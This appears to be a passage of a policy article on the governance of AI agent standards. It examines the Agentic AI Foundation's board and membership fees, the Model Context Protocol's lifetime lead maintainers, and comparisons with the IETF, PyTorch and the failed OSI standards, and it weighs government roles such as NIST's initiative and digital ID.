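According to the fee list on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, Gold members pay at least $200,000 and together elect one director. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size, and have no seat. Associate membership is free for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies but carries no vote. The foundation had 305 members in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and eight of them held eight of the nine board seats. If the board decides by simple majority, the Gold members' director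 can decide a vote only when the other eight split evenly.

The eight companies include fierce competitors, so they won't always agree. During a three-year start-up period, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which donated the foundation's first projects, each have the additional power to veto changes to the charter, an increase in the number of Platinum members or the admission of a new project.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation bodies, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation. Neither caps the number of Platinum members or has this kind of start-up veto, and both give Silver members up to three board seats. Control of the AAIF is therefore unusually concentrated, even for an industry foundation.

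The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own leadership within the AAIF. The rules on MCP's website give two lead maintainers the final say. They can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers, who vote on changes to the protocol. There are currently six core maintainers besides the two leads. According to the project's contributor guide, the lead role is "held for life".

Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. A change then needs approval from a Linux Foundation company and from two-thirds of the core maintainers, who serve at the lead maintainers' discretion. MCP's rules allow roles to be revoked for misconduct or long inactivity, but they don't specify who could revoke a lead maintainer's role. In PyTorch, which also has a dominant lead maintainer, a large majority of the core maintainers can remove that person.

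| | IETF | AAIF | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone | Member organisations, with some events and meetings open to all | Anyone |
| Who chooses the leaders | Ten randomly drawn participants | Mainly the eight Platinum members | The lead maintainers |
| How long leaders serve | Usually two years | The eight companies have no fixed limit | Lead maintainers serve for life |
| How participants can remove a leader | Petition and recall committee | No route for the wider community | No clear route for a lead maintainer |

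MCP's maintainers, like the IETF's participants, hold their roles as individuals. According to a copy of MCP's original governance proposal, this should stop any one organisation from taking over. But all the current lead and core maintainers work for the AAIF's Platinum members. As at the IETF, an engineer whose employer sells AI agents may find it hard to ignore what the employer wants.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's lead maintainers could favour their employer's products, block a feature that would help a competitor or neglect an inconvenient security measure. They do not claim that anyone has abused this power. Developers are free to copy MCP and start a rival version, but most of the companies that might support one already back MCP.

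### The defence of concentrated control

A small group can act quickly and keep a growing protocol coherent. It may also be better at security, because if two people can approve a stricter default in the official kits, users don't have to wait for thousands of developers to agree. HTTPS supports this argument, since warnings from a few browser makers did more to spread encryption than most website owners had done voluntarily in two decades.

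Bucknall and colleagues recognise a tension between their two conclusions, since the concentrated power that worries them could help prevent a security deficit. They assess how MCP's leaders make decisions and who can take part, but not whether the decisions are good.

The browser example has limits, because browser makers competed for users who could switch fairly easily, and website owners could install a certificate without giving up anything to a competitor. MCP's leaders have the power to impose security but may not use it, since they turned down a stricter default in the dispute over local servers. A recall rule like PyTorch's would let the lead maintainers act quickly while allowing others to remove them if they acted badly.

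The AAIF's leaders had argued that the foundation was open before the paper appeared in October. In February, the board's chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, wrote that the foundation's job was to keep the technology from developing under "the proprietary control of a few companies". Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, wrote that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings and that members of every tier can join its working groups. Pineda (2026), in *A Stronger Voice*, added in June that members can propose and lead such groups, though it had been unclear how those who wanted to help could take part.

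David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of the two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), said in April 2026 that the project's governance had hardly changed and was still "very bottoms up" (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026). The project announced that month that Den Delimarsky would join him as a lead maintainer, and presented its governance rules as a way to keep any one person from becoming a bottleneck (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

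The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reports that speakers at a later panel credited the foundation with giving competitors neutral ground to work together. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on an MCP extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation, and several competing products support it.

These replies show that outsiders can contribute and that rivals can cooperate. They don't answer the objection about who has the final say, because a company can lead a working group and still have no vote when the board considers its proposal.

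Better voting rules might not be enough to stop one company from taking control either. Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* compares MCP with Android, whose basic code is open source. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install Google's other apps, and in 2018 the European Commission fined Google 4.34 billion euros over such practices. Google could control the market without closing the code because customers wanted the products built on it.

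Something similar could happen with MCP. Several AI companies now run the whole agent on their servers, where their own search tools may respond faster than outside MCP tools. Developers would then have a reason to choose the companies' tools even though the protocol treats all tools alike. Asimov's Addendum suggests letting developers run their MCP tools on the same cloud servers as the agent, which would remove most of the delay.

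### Governments and the lesson of OSI

If companies have too much control, governments could write the standards instead. They tried this in the 1980s with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed it with what is now the ITU's standards arm. OSI had support from the European Community, national telephone companies, and computer makers including IBM.

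OSI's designers wanted complete specifications before anyone built the systems. National delegations negotiated the specifications over several years, and each compromise made the result more complicated and harder to implement. The IETF expected proposals to come with working software and revised them after people had tried them. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought in so many users that replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and governments dropped their requirements to use OSI.

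This is strong evidence against writing a large standard by committee before anyone has tested it, but weaker evidence against government involvement in general. The US Defense Department paid for TCP/IP, and on 1 January 1983 the ARPANET's managers switched off the older protocol, forcing everyone to move. The order to use HTTPS on federal websites also worked. In both cases, officials required something that engineers had already built. Part of OSI also survived as X.509, the format of today's web certificates.

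In the United States, NIST seems to have taken this approach with agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, works with industry's protocols. Its stated aims include trusted adoption of agents and American dominance in the technology. In October, NIST joined the AAIF as an associate member, so it can take part in discussions but has no vote. The ITU and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, are also working on agent standards.

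Bucknall and colleagues expect slow formal processes to lose to faster industry projects, as OSI's did. They advise governments to accept that a company's protocol can become the standard without official approval, and to judge a project's claims of openness by how it operates.

Chan also expects companies to build most agent infrastructure, and considers large government intervention unwarranted so far. But a business's agent may need to prove its owner's identity to a supplier, and only the government can provide the means, such as a public key, to check an official ID. Chan thinks this would cost little where digital IDs already exist. Estonia, for example, has since 2002 issued ID cards that can sign documents. An Estonian could in principle use one to sign a limited grant of authority for an agent, and a foreign shop could check it.

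For most other infrastructure, Chan would have governments watch for three problems before they step in:

- **Security.** Companies may spend too little on it, because customers often can't see the difference until something goes wrong.
- **Neutrality.** A platform could give its own agents faster access than a competitor's.
- **Interoperability.** An agent's good reputation on one platform might not carry over to another, which would discourage its owner from leaving.

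For example, consumer agencies could test new agents for these problems, and cybersecurity agencies could look for weaknesses. If they found serious problems, governments could regulate companies, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up a trusted institution. Chan warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure themselves and that people may avoid a government system because they fear surveillance.

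Chan's argument doesn't fully address the risk of waiting for evidence. If Bucknall and colleagues are right that standards become harder to change over time, a government that steps in only once a problem is obvious may find that too many people already depend on the flawed version. Requiring certification for the government's own critical MCP servers would be a modest early step that creates demand for secure tools without forcing a design on anyone else.

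### Whether open protocols still disperse power

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy analyst who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) that AI has reversed the internet's political effects. In his view, the early internet dispersed power because nobody owned TCP/IP or HTTP. People could publish, build a service or leave one without a central authority's permission. Large companies later dominated much of the internet, but their services still ran on protocols they didn't own, so alternatives remained possible.

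A few companies control the leading AI systems, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. Some of these companies also run the main cloud services, search engines and app stores. Komaitis concludes from this that AI concentrates the power that the internet spread out, and that AI has almost no chance of helping democracy on balance. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since Komaitis also describes open-source models and cooperative projects that give users more control.

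Concentration among model companies is a serious reason to doubt that open agent protocols will have the same effect as TCP/IP. The internet's design left most decisions to the computers at each end, which dispersed power because universities, companies and individuals ran those computers themselves. MCP also leaves most decisions to the ends, but one end usually relies on a model from one of a few companies, several of which sit on the AAIF's board. An open protocol lets Ana's agent use any hotel's tools, but the company behind the model can still influence which hotel the agent recommends.

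Komaitis wants people to be able to move between AI systems, combine models from different makers and choose public or cooperative alternatives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps a little, because a tool built for one company's agent can work with another's. To switch companies easily, a user would also need to take their agent's memory, permissions and reputation with them, and MCP doesn't provide for that.
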